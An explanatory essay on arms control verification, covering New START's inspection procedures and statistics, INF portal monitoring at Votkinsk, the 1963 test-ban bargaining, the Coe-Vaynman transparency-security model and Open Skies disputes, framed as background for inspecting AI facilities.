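# Russia's suspension of New START inspections and what it implies for inspecting AI facilities

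## Why states admit inspectors and why they refuse them

New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side's long-range nuclear forces and let each side inspect the other's nuclear bases at short notice. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Before they had resumed, Russia closed its sites to American inspectors in August 2022. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty, which meant that it stopped carrying out the treaty without withdrawing from it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In roughly the same years, researchers worried about advanced artificial intelligence were drafting proposals for international agreements on it, and some of those proposals depend on inspectors visiting data centres. How far anyone can rely on such proposals depends partly on why states admit inspectors at all.

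### What each kind of check can show

Verification means checking whether a treaty partner is keeping its promises. Nuclear treaties have combined several methods, and the example of a single missile in an underground silo shows why one is not enough.

Missile silos are large and fixed, so given time a satellite can photograph all of them and an analyst can count them. Diplomats call satellites, signals interception and similar methods "national technical means". A state runs them itself, from outside, and needs nobody's permission. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, and some missiles carry several. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev described this limit of overhead photography to the American ambassador in July 1962, in a conversation reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. He said his own people had shown him overhead photographs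 of factories, and the photographs did not show what the factories produced.

A treaty that caps warheads therefore relies on the owner to report how many its missiles carry. In a data exchange, each side periodically hands over a list of its treaty-limited items, with their types and locations. Notifications keep the list current: the owner sends a message whenever it moves, converts, eliminates or launches an item. Both are only claims, but they are useful because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. If the list gives forty silos at a base and a satellite finds forty-one, the owner has to explain the difference. Satellites can't count the warheads under a nose cone, though, so the other side still has to take the owner's word for that number.

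On-site inspection closes that gap. An inspector picks a missile from the list, travels to it and checks that it carries the declared number of warheads, as American and Russian inspectors did under New START. Each visit covers only one place on one day, but it is effective because the host doesn't know in advance which missile the inspector will pick. Most visits are routine, and a party can make a set number each year without accusing the host of anything. A party can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects a breach.

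All this concerns rivals who both keep weapons and check each other. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that people who apply nuclear history to AI often confuse this kind of arms control verification with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA safeguards look inside a country's civilian nuclear programme to detect in good time whether anyone has diverted enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. Arms control verification has no standard form, so the parties write a protocol for each treaty, and the thing they check is usually military. The host therefore usually has to expose more, because a missile base holds far more secrets than a power reactor about how its owner would fight a war.

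### The transparency-security tradeoff

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals' fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they seldom agree to limit arms, explains much less than it seems to. Rivals should want such a deal, because arms are expensive and two states that build them in step often end up roughly where they began, only poorer. If one state fears that the other will cheat, the other can relieve that fear by allowing inspections. The remaining question is why states so often refuse to allow them.

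Their answer comes from a model with two states. One of them, B, might arm; the other, A, wants to stop it, and can make B a generous offer, respond by arming, or attack. In each round B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in arms. Investing costs *k* and succeeds within the round with probability *λ*. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. With some of their notation condensed, B will keep to a deal when

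δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It equals the chance of success times *G*, minus the cost, where *G* is what B gains from being newly armed compared with being caught and punished. On the left, *S* is what the two sides together save by having a deal, and A can use some of that saving to reward B for complying. B loses the reward if its cheating is exposed, either because it succeeds in arming and reveals the result or because A catches it in the attempt. The factor *δ* discounts for delay. *τ* must be higher if *G* is larger or B can arm faster. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest *τ* that satisfies the condition the transparency requirement.

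Sometimes satellites and spies are enough to reach that level, and the two states can sign what the article calls a closed deal, which involves no inspectors. Otherwise B has to open up. A then becomes more likely to catch cheating, but it also learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race, such as where to aim and what is broken. The more A learns, the more it stands to gain from attacking or outbuilding B, until at some level of openness A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to honour the deal. B expects this, so it will not open that far, and this limit on its openness is called the security requirement.

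So a deal with inspectors requires some minimum amount of monitoring and can allow only some maximum, and it is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If the minimum is higher, negotiating over the number of visits or the hours of notice won't produce a deal, even though both states would be better off with a treaty.

In the model, distrust prevents a deal only when monitoring would also leak information of military use. Without that leak, B could accept perfect monitoring without putting itself at a disadvantage, so a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The proofs that accompany Coe and Vaynman's article also show that without a deal, B stays closed even when everyone already knows it is arming. It does so to protect its chances in a fight, so a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

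Coe and Vaynman's most painful example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction happened at sites tied to Saddam Hussein's survival, especially his palaces and the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him personally. Washington was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings of meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This one mechanism may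 be too little to support the claim about the war, but it is hard to explain otherwise why Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at those sites.

A state may also refuse inspectors to hide weakness. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could easily follow. They never limited armies or air forces, which civilian factories and conscripts made so hard to count that only inspectors could have verified the limits. The British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down, which its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

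The severity of the tradeoff depends on what else is near the thing being inspected. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow. But turning their product into a bomb is a small, quick job that a state could do at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter those bases to check a ban on it. Secretive states lose more from each visit than open ones because outsiders know less about them. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a neutral monitor could avoid the tradeoff by reporting only whether the host is complying. This works only if both sides trust the monitor, and a rival's spies can undermine that trust, as happened in Iraq.

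Better sensors might also replace inspectors, as they once did for missile launchers. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers on each side, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. By the time of SALT I, the arms limitation agreement of 1972, satellites could reliably count launchers, though not the missiles themselves. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators therefore limited launchers.

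In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman is mostly pessimistic about whether new monitoring technology will make agreements more likely. A satellite passes overhead whether or not there is a treaty, so using its pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new. But when the host has to let a sensor into its facility, a more capable sensor is also more useful for spying. The host therefore needs "demonstrable control", a way to know exactly what the device has collected. Human inspectors offer little of this, because the host can decide where they go and confiscate their notes but cannot stop them from looking around or remembering what they saw. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution offers more. An advanced device may offer less than the camera, since proving that it records only the agreed data can mean revealing how it works, which its owner may want to keep secret. Vaynman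 expects small satellites to make agreements more likely. She expects the use of AI to analyse monitoring data to make them less likely, because hosts cannot tell what an algorithm might infer from the data they hand over.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators faced this tradeoff long before anyone modelled it. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that a conference of scientists in Geneva that summer concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five. But underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, in describing the scientists' findings, puts the likely demands for inspection at perhaps 100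 a year, even counting only disturbances of five kilotons or more. The early American figure of twenty inspections a year came from the idea of inspecting a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory.

The United States then lowered its number from between twelve and twenty to between eight and ten, according to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Khrushchev had offered two or three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four. The negotiator denied it. By April 1963 the Soviet number was three and the Western number was seven, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to Burr and Montford, if the two sides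 could agree on inspection procedures. They could not agree on those either. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and leave the procedures for later, and the Western governments wanted the reverse.

Suppose that one secret test was hidden among a hundred ambiguous tremors and that inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. Three visits would find it 3 percent of the time and seven visits 7 percent, so the four missing inspections would have added 4 percentage points. The real odds were higher, because inspectors would choose better than that and a useful test programme takes more than one explosion. Still, no seismologist could have said that seven inspections were enough and three were not. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls each number a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

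The Soviets worried that inspectors would spy. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage while inspectors were on their way to a site. This was an early form of what negotiators now call managed access, in which the host may shield sensitive things as long as the inspector can still check the agreed point. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Khrushchev was not persuaded. On 15 July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, the American envoy, that a cat may promise to eat only the mice, but nobody should leave it alone with the bacon. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

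He had some grounds for this. American policy under President Eisenhower had drawn on the conviction that inspection would help open Soviet society to outside observers as well as detect nuclear tests. Khrushchev also had weakness to hide, as the Admiralty had thirty years before. In his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The American ambassador had guessed as much a year before the Moscow talks.

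At that July meeting Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and agreed to discuss a ban that needed none. The treaty the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, the only kind for which Washington had insisted on inspectors, and underground testing became routine.

This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument closely, but the number of inspections each side would accept also depended on politics. Khrushchev was willing to accept three inspections in January 1963 and none in July, and it is doubtful that his military secrets had changed much in between. The political situation had changed, including his quarrel with China, which Harriman thought he hoped to isolate through a test ban. The minimum the Americans would accept depended partly on new data about how hard it was to tell underground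 tests from earthquakes, which turned out to be wrong, and partly on conservative senators who wanted an ironclad system. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty over verification only because inspection exposes military secrets. If it exposed none, the other side would grant whatever the hawks asked for. That seems right, but it still leaves the minimum one side demands and the maximum the other allows as matters of perception, and after the event one can usually find perceptions that match the outcome.

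*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) examines a prior question, whether the rivals are willing to negotiate at all. The tradeoff explains how two governments that want a treaty can fail to get one. It explains much less about when they will want one, or when a government will reassess the value of its secrets. Moscow was slow to do so, accepting no agreement with inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s.

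## Inspection from the INF Treaty to New START, 1987 to 2020

The Soviet Union opened its missile sites to American inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Over the next few years, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, writes in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* that later treaties followed the INF Treaty's example.

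### Watching the factory gate

Once the old missiles were gone, each side still had to know that the other was not building new ones. The Soviet Union had produced its banned SS-20 missiles at the Votkinsk plant in the Udmurt region. The plant went on making longer-range missiles, which the treaty allowed. A satellite could photograph a railway wagon leaving the plant but not the missile inside the canister.

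According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and thirty days later each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors at the gate of one of the other's former missile plants. The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets chose a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

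A Soviet team of 22 men under Colonel Anatoly Samarin reached Utah on 2 July. They began monitoring three days later, working 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals. At Votkinsk, the American commander met Soviet escorts and plant officials frequently in the first weeks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, they discussed treaty rights, construction schedules and technical data on the monitoring equipment. They also discussed whether each country was treating the other's inspectors as well as its own were being treated, which mattered because Soviet inspectors were already at work in Utah. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, had begun meeting in Geneva in June. The Federation of American Scientists lists problems at the two plants among the commission's major topics for the next 18 months, even though watching a gate is about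 as simple as inspection gets.

The negotiators limited these inspection rights to thirteen years, the length of the American mission that The Moscow Times (2012) later described. The rights expired at the end of May 2001. The ban itself had no end date, so from then on each side had to verify the other's compliance without on-site inspections.

That arrangement failed over a single missile. From at least 2013, the United States told Russia it was concerned about a breach. It eventually named the missile as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, and assessed that it could fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied breaking the treaty. According to an American government report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), Washington had given Moscow details including the Russian designator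 for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

By then, neither side still had an inspection right it could use to examine the missile. I doubt the case is strong enough to conclude that inspectors would have saved the treaty, or that they wouldn't have.

The dispute was about how far the missile could fly, which inspectors could not have determined by looking at a parked launcher. Flight tests reveal a missile's range, and the United States already had evidence about those tests. Visits could have settled smaller questions, such as the missile's dimensions and where Russia kept it, and regular contact might have given both governments a forum to discuss the dispute before their positions hardened.

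### START I and the problem of counting

While the INF Treaty banned a class of missiles, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, capped the number of long-range ones. That made checking harder, because inspectors had to establish how many there were. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) counts nine types of inspection under START I. The Federation of American Scientists explains, for example, that after an exercise in which mobile missiles left their bases, the visiting side could choose up to 40 percent of those bases at random and inspect them. START I also provided for continuous monitoring, under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

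Even so, the parties counted deployed warheads only indirectly. They counted silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, assumed that each working launcher held a working missile, and multiplied by an agreed number of warheads for that type. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that this number was usually the most warheads the missile had carried in tests. The rule was easy to apply but became badly inaccurate as the two countries took warheads off their missiles. In the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, the rule gave the United States over 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon put the real figure below 2,200.

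START I expired on 5 December 2009. The 2002 Moscow Treaty was still in force, but it had no verification provisions of its own, so the inspections stopped. In June 2010, General Kevin Chilton, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, warned Congress that without a new treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing" (quoted in Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). The gap lasted fourteen months, until New START took effect on 5 February 2011.

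### What New START let each side check

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Both sides met these caps, known as the central limits, by the deadline of 5 February 2018.

Each deployed missile now counted toward the warhead cap as the number of re-entry vehicles it actually carried. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. The negotiators made an exception for bombers, agreeing to count each nuclear bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector would normally have found zero.

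Every six months the two sides exchanged updated figures. They also put a unique identifier, usually the factory serial number, on each missile and bomber and listed it in a shared database. If a missile was found away from its listed location, its owner was in breach, even if the total was correct. This made hiding a spare missile riskier, because a single sighting would be enough to establish a breach.

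Notifications kept the database current between exchanges. The two countries sent 1,800 of them in the first treaty year, about five a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For example, the United States had to tell Russia whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains that the owner also had to report within 48 hours when a missile or other limited item left the plant. These reports replaced the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, since New START stationed none at missile factories. Inspectors could check a report only later, by looking for the missile at the location listed in the database.

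The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other national technical means. To increase openness, it provided for an exchange of telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight (U.S. State Department, 2010).

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were Type Two inspections, at places with only non-deployed ones, such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that a Type One inspection combined two jobs START I had handled separately: checking the base's declared data and counting re-entry vehicles. Counting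 each Type One inspection as two brings the New START total to 28. Russia also had fewer nuclear sites left to inspect.

Both countries used the quota heavily. Each made all 18 inspections allowed in the first treaty year. By October of the second year, the State Department's table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* showed 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones, with months still to go. The quota allowed the two sides at most 324 inspections in total over the nine full treaty years before the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020.

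The two sides often timed their inspections to coincide. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later. A Russian escort who made an inspection difficult could expect the Americans to do the same to his colleagues in the United States.

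### A Type One visit, hour by hour

The long *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* contains the rules for a visit, such as one by an American team that wants to check a missile in a Russian silo.

Well before the flight, Russia approves the type of aircraft and the names of the inspectors, at least two of whom must speak Russian. The Americans give notice that they are coming, but they do not yet have to name the base. They bring modest equipment, including tape measures, magnetic compasses, flashlights, pocket calculators and a hundred tamper-proof seals.

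At hour zero the inspectors' plane lands at an agreed airport, called a point of entry. Russian escorts examine the equipment and may impound anything they think could be used for a purpose other than inspection. Russia chooses a satellite navigation system and supplies two receivers, which the team will later use to confirm that it is at the right silo. The inspectors test the receivers at reference points with agreed coordinates, then seal them in a case.

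By hour four the team leader must tell the escorts, in writing, which type of inspection the team will make and at which base.

Within an hour of that deadline, the host must freeze movement at the base. No missile may leave, nor may any covered object or closed vehicle large enough to hide one. Any mobile launchers or submarines at the base must stay too. Crews may not open closed silo doors or start work to add or remove re-entry vehicles. The only exception is work to deal with an emergency. The freeze is the most important rule in the procedure, because without it the host could remove or hide evidence while the inspectors travel.

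The host then takes the team to the base. If the team is going on to another inspection, the annex requires the host to get it to the next site within 24 hours after that site is named.

When the inspectors arrive, the Russians give them a list showing how many warheads each missile at the base carries. The team leader chooses a missile only after receiving this list. The freeze then continues only for that missile's launcher, until the inspectors reach it.

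At the silo, the escort unseals a receiver and reads the coordinates. They must match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres north to south. If they do not match, the escort tries another spot and then the other receiver. If the coordinates still do not match, the inspectors record this in their report and continue the inspection. They do the same if the seals on the equipment are broken or the radiation detectors are faulty, so the host cannot end a visit by supplying bad equipment. The parties take any dispute to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body for questions about carrying out the treaty.

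The escort chooses where the inspectors stand, normally within 50 metres of the silo's edge. They watch the door open and keep the top of the silo in sight, along with any vehicle used to remove part of the missile. Their main interest is the front section, which holds the re-entry vehicles. If the Russians detach it inside the silo, each inspector may look into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that all of it has come off. The inspectors may search the transport van beforehand and follow it to the viewing room. They may also search the room, then guard or seal every exit while the Russians prepare the front section out of sight.

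The preparation consists mainly of putting on covers. The Russians may put a rigid or soft cover over each re-entry vehicle and over the platform that holds the vehicles. Each re-entry vehicle needs its own cover, because inspectors couldn't count the vehicles under one large sheet. Before the covers go on, the inspectors may look at them and measure the rigid ones.

Then each inspector gets up to 15 minutes to count the covered cones on the front section, from no more than five metres away. If the list gives three warheads for that missile, there should be three cones. Afterwards the inspectors search the room again for any re-entry vehicle left out of the count.

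Sometimes a cover hides something that the Russians say is not a warhead, such as a decoy. They must then satisfy the inspectors that it is non-nuclear, and they may choose to do so with a neutron detector. The escort first takes two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile, in a place where the average is under 450 counts. If the average is *B*, the object passes when the average of two readings near it is no higher than

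*B* + 4√*B*

With a background (*B*) of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of their average. The background and the object's count are each averages of two readings, so the difference between them also varies by about √*B*, and an object that emits no neutrons would exceed the threshold by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. Inspectors do not use the detector on acknowledged warheads. The formula applies to an object the crew has moved away from the missile. If the object stays on the front section, the parties use a different multiplier, and the host may shield the detector from the warheads nearby.

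Meanwhile, other inspectors check the maintenance area, where they compare the identifiers on spare missiles with the declared data. If something looks wrong, they may ask for a photograph, which the escort takes with a Russian camera and prints on a Russian printer. The inspectors check that the picture is in focus, both sides sign it, and it goes into the report.

### How much ten visits could catch

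All that effort checks one missile. Whether it deters cheating depends on how many missiles the cheating involves.

Suppose that one missile in six carries undeclared warheads and that inspectors choose one missile at random on each visit. The chance of catching at least one such missile after *n* visits is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ, so inspectors would have a 42 percent chance after three visits and an 84 percent chance after ten. The chance falls quickly if a smaller share of missiles is in breach, but it rises again as visits accumulate if the cheating goes on for years.

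| Share of missiles with undeclared warheads | 3 visits | 10 visits (one year) | 50 visits (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 42% | 84% | over 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 1 in 50 | 6% | 18% | 64% |

These figures assume that every missile is equally likely to be inspected, that each visit is an independent draw, and that the inspectors count correctly. They also assume that the host cannot remove the extra warheads after learning where the team is going, which seems reasonable for a silo because the freeze starts within an hour of the deadline for naming the base. Finally, they assume that the host's list omits the extra warheads. If the list included them, the missile would match it, and analysts could spot the problem only by comparing the lists from different bases with the national total.

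Air base inspections also counted toward the ten visits. On such a visit, a side could look at up to three bombers but learned nothing about what was on the missiles.

A government trying to avoid detection would put its extra warheads on a few missiles and leave the rest alone. Suppose it has 300 missiles and wants 50 warheads more than the cap of 1,550 allows. If it puts one extra warhead on each of 50 missiles, ten random visits have an 84 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If it puts five on each of ten missiles, assuming they have room, the chance falls to 29 percent. Inspectors can improve their chances by using intelligence to choose where to go. Even without that, the government would risk exposure every year for an advantage of about 3 percent, which seems unlikely to be worthwhile. A larger and more useful breach would involve more missiles, so inspectors would be more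 likely to detect it.

Random visits worked under New START because the treaty began with a complete list. Khrushchev and Kennedy had no list of underground tests to check and were bargaining over visits to unexplained tremors. New START's inspectors could visit only declared sites and sites that had once been on the list, so they depended on satellites to find missiles that a country had never declared.

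### The dispute over converted launchers

Accurate warhead counts do not help if the parties disagree about which launchers still belong in the total. Under New START, a launcher or bomber counted toward the total until its owner eliminated it or converted it so that it could no longer deliver nuclear weapons.

START I had required the owner of an unwanted silo to dig it out to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. New START kept those options and also let the owner fill the silo with rubble and gravel, or devise another method. The Congressional Research Service explains that the owner might have to demonstrate a method of its own, but the other side could not veto it. This suited the United States, which had 100 empty silos that it had never destroyed and that still counted under START I. Filling them with gravel was cheap, and a gravel-filled silo is hard to mistake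 for a working one.

Russia objected to American conversions that left the equipment in service. The United States had disabled some launch tubes on submarines that still carried missiles in others, and it had converted some B-52H bombers to conventional weapons while keeping others nuclear. Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversion of 56 Trident missile launchers and 41 B-52Hs. The United States replied that it had carried out the conversions as the treaty required. The 97 disputed launchers and bombers equaled about an eighth of the 800 that the treaty allowed, so whether they still counted could determine whether the United States was within its limits.

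The inspection rules supported part of each side's case. Before a converted tube stopped counting, the owner had to show the other side what it had changed, in a visit called an exhibition, and record the features that distinguished the converted tube. On later visits, up to five inspectors could look into the tube, check for each of those features and confirm that it "remains incapable of launching" a submarine missile. They could also examine everything crews had removed from it. Russia could therefore tell whether a tube had changed since the exhibition. But if Russian experts doubted at the exhibition that the conversion had disabled the tube, seeing the same features again would not persuade them. They wanted to know how hard the conversion would be to reverse, which is difficult to judge from a visual check.

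The two governments had less trouble when every aircraft of a type was converted to a non-nuclear role. The United States converted all its B-1B bombers and held a single exhibition to show the Russians that the planes could no longer use nuclear weapons. The B-52H was harder because nuclear and converted versions both remained in use. The treaty required that inspectors be able to tell the two versions apart, and it kept them at separate bases unless the parties agreed otherwise.

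Russia and the United States were still letting each other inspect, but they disagreed about what an inspection proved. A more precise definition of a converted launcher, agreed before the United States carried out the conversions, might have settled the dispute, whereas more visits would not have.

### What the host could keep hidden

New START's procedures are a thorough example of managed access. The two sides agreed that inspectors would check a number, such as how many re-entry vehicles a missile carried. An American inspector could learn that a missile carried three without learning their exact shape, what was inside them or how they sat on the platform. The inspector did not have to establish that each contained a working warhead, because the treaty counted re-entry vehicles, and an empty one would still have counted toward Russia's limit.

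The host controlled most of what the inspectors could record. It supplied the camera and navigation receivers, chose the viewing positions and decided when to open the silo. Inspectors could not use their personal electronics at the site. This comes close to Vaynman's "demonstrable control", at least for the devices. The two sides let each other examine devices they distrusted. Before using a new model of neutron detector on a visit, a side had to provide a sample for the other to buy or examine. The other side could later partly dismantle the detector sets kept at the airport.

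The inspections left some militarily important things hidden. New START did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage, so inspectors did not count them. Many missiles could also carry more warheads than their owners had put on them. Inspectors on a Type One visit could confirm that a missile carried three re-entry vehicles that day, but a government with spare warheads in storage could add more later. The other side would depend on the next inspection to find out.

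## The loss of inspection and overflight rights in Europe, 2007 to 2023

New START covered only long-range nuclear weapons. European governments had three other agreements for monitoring conventional forces and their exercises. The Treaty on Open Skies let them fly over one another's territory with cameras. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped heavy weapons and allowed inspections of army bases. The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments, provided for smaller visits and a yearly exchange of military data. By the end of 2023, other governments could not in practice use any of the three to inspect or fly over Russia.

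### How an Open Skies flight worked

President Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights in 1955, two years before the first satellite, and the Soviet Union refused. President George H.W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 24 countries, including the United States and Russia, signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It took effect on 1 January 2002. The treaty had 34 members, which had made 1,500 flights by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

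The Open Skies Treaty let crews photograph any part of a member's territory from the air. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that no party could declare a site off limits. The treaty gave crews no right to enter bases or buildings.

Each party had to accept a fixed quota of flights a year and could make no more flights than it accepted. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*. No single country could take more than half of another's quota. The first allocation gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and those two countries four over the United States.

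Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), the United States had to give Russia at least 72 hours' notice before an American crew arrived to photograph, for example, a base in Siberia, but it did not have to reveal the route at that point. Russia could insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the Americans inspected its cameras. Otherwise, the Russians inspected the American aircraft after it landed.

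The Americans then had to hand over a plan of the exact route at least 24 hours before takeoff. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It could propose changes only because of weather, trouble at an airfield or a breach of the treaty's planning rules, and no change could put any part of Russia's territory out of view. The flight had to end within 96 hours of the crew's arrival.

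The Open Skies treaty limited still and video cameras to a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that would blur into one. This is enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The treaty also allowed infrared scanners and radar, though Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the parties were using only still and video cameras. Any party could help certify a new type of aircraft and its sensors before its first mission.

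The camera lenses stayed covered on the way into and out of Russia, and the covers could be removed only from outside the aircraft. During the flight, Russia could have at least two monitors and an interpreter on board. Nobody could transmit the pictures from the air. After landing, the two sides sealed the film together. Russia received a full copy, and any other party could buy one.

Open Skies flights are one of the best examples of Vaynman's "demonstrable control", because Russia knew where the cameras had pointed, how sharp they were and what was on every frame. But Open Skies had nothing like New START's freeze on movement, so a commander who learned the route a day ahead had plenty of time to drive his vehicles into a shed. The flights were useful for watching things an army cannot easily hide, such as new barracks, railway lines and large concentrations of troops.

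### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the 2019 exercise

The longest dispute was over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region on the Baltic coast, separated from the rest of the country by Poland and Lithuania. After a Polish crew flew back and forth across it in 2014, Russia limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed missions of 5,000 to 6,500 kilometres over Russia and Belarus, depending on the starting airfield, so a crew could fly at most a tenth of its allowed distance over Kaliningrad.

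*Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) gives both sides' accounts of the limit on flights over Kaliningrad. The United States called the limit a violation. Russia complained that the Polish flight had obstructed the region's narrow airspace and its only international airport, at serious cost, and said Western crews could still photograph between 77 and 98 percent of Kaliningrad in one flight.

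Russia's figures are believable. Kaliningrad is roughly 200 kilometres long and 100 wide, so a crew allowed 500 kilometres could fly its length twice and pass within about 25 kilometres of nearly every place in it. But Open Skies aircraft flew below 5,000 metres. From that height, the line of sight to a place 25 kilometres to one side meets the ground at an angle of about 11 degrees, and a building ten metres high hides the fifty metres behind it. A crew could therefore have photographed nearly all of Kaliningrad while learning little about much of it.

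The treaty's text favours the American side. It gives observation flights priority over regular air traffic, which weakens the complaint about the airport. It forbids a crew from circling a point or crossing its own path twice at the same spot, but not from flying back and forth along parallel lines.

The United States retaliated in 2016 by restricting Russian flights over the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and the missile interceptor fields at Fort Greely, Alaska. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) adds the Aleutian Islands. Russia protested that it could observe "just 2.7 percent" of Alaska in a flight. That figure is misleading as a comparison with Kaliningrad, because Alaska is about a hundred times larger and 2.7 percent of it is still more than twice Kaliningrad's area. Russia's underlying complaint was reasonable, though, since the United States was limiting flights over its own sensitive sites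 while accusing Russia of doing so.

The dispute over Georgia was more about the status of two regions than about what cameras could see. Under the treaty, aircraft had to stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state that had not joined. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Neither belonged to the treaty, so Russia closed a ten-kilometre strip along their borders. *Crocodile tears* (2020), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, dates enforcement of the ban to 2010. Almost every other government regarded the two regions as part of Georgia, which was a party to the treaty, so in their view the ten-kilometre rule did not apply.

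Moscow argued that crews could photograph the strip without entering it. It was probably right, since the treaty allowed cameras to cover the ground up to 50 kilometres on either side of the flight path. But a government that accepted the closure would have seemed to recognise Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states. Russia raised the same problem when it chose an airfield in Crimea as a refuelling stop, because landing there would seem to acknowledge the annexation.

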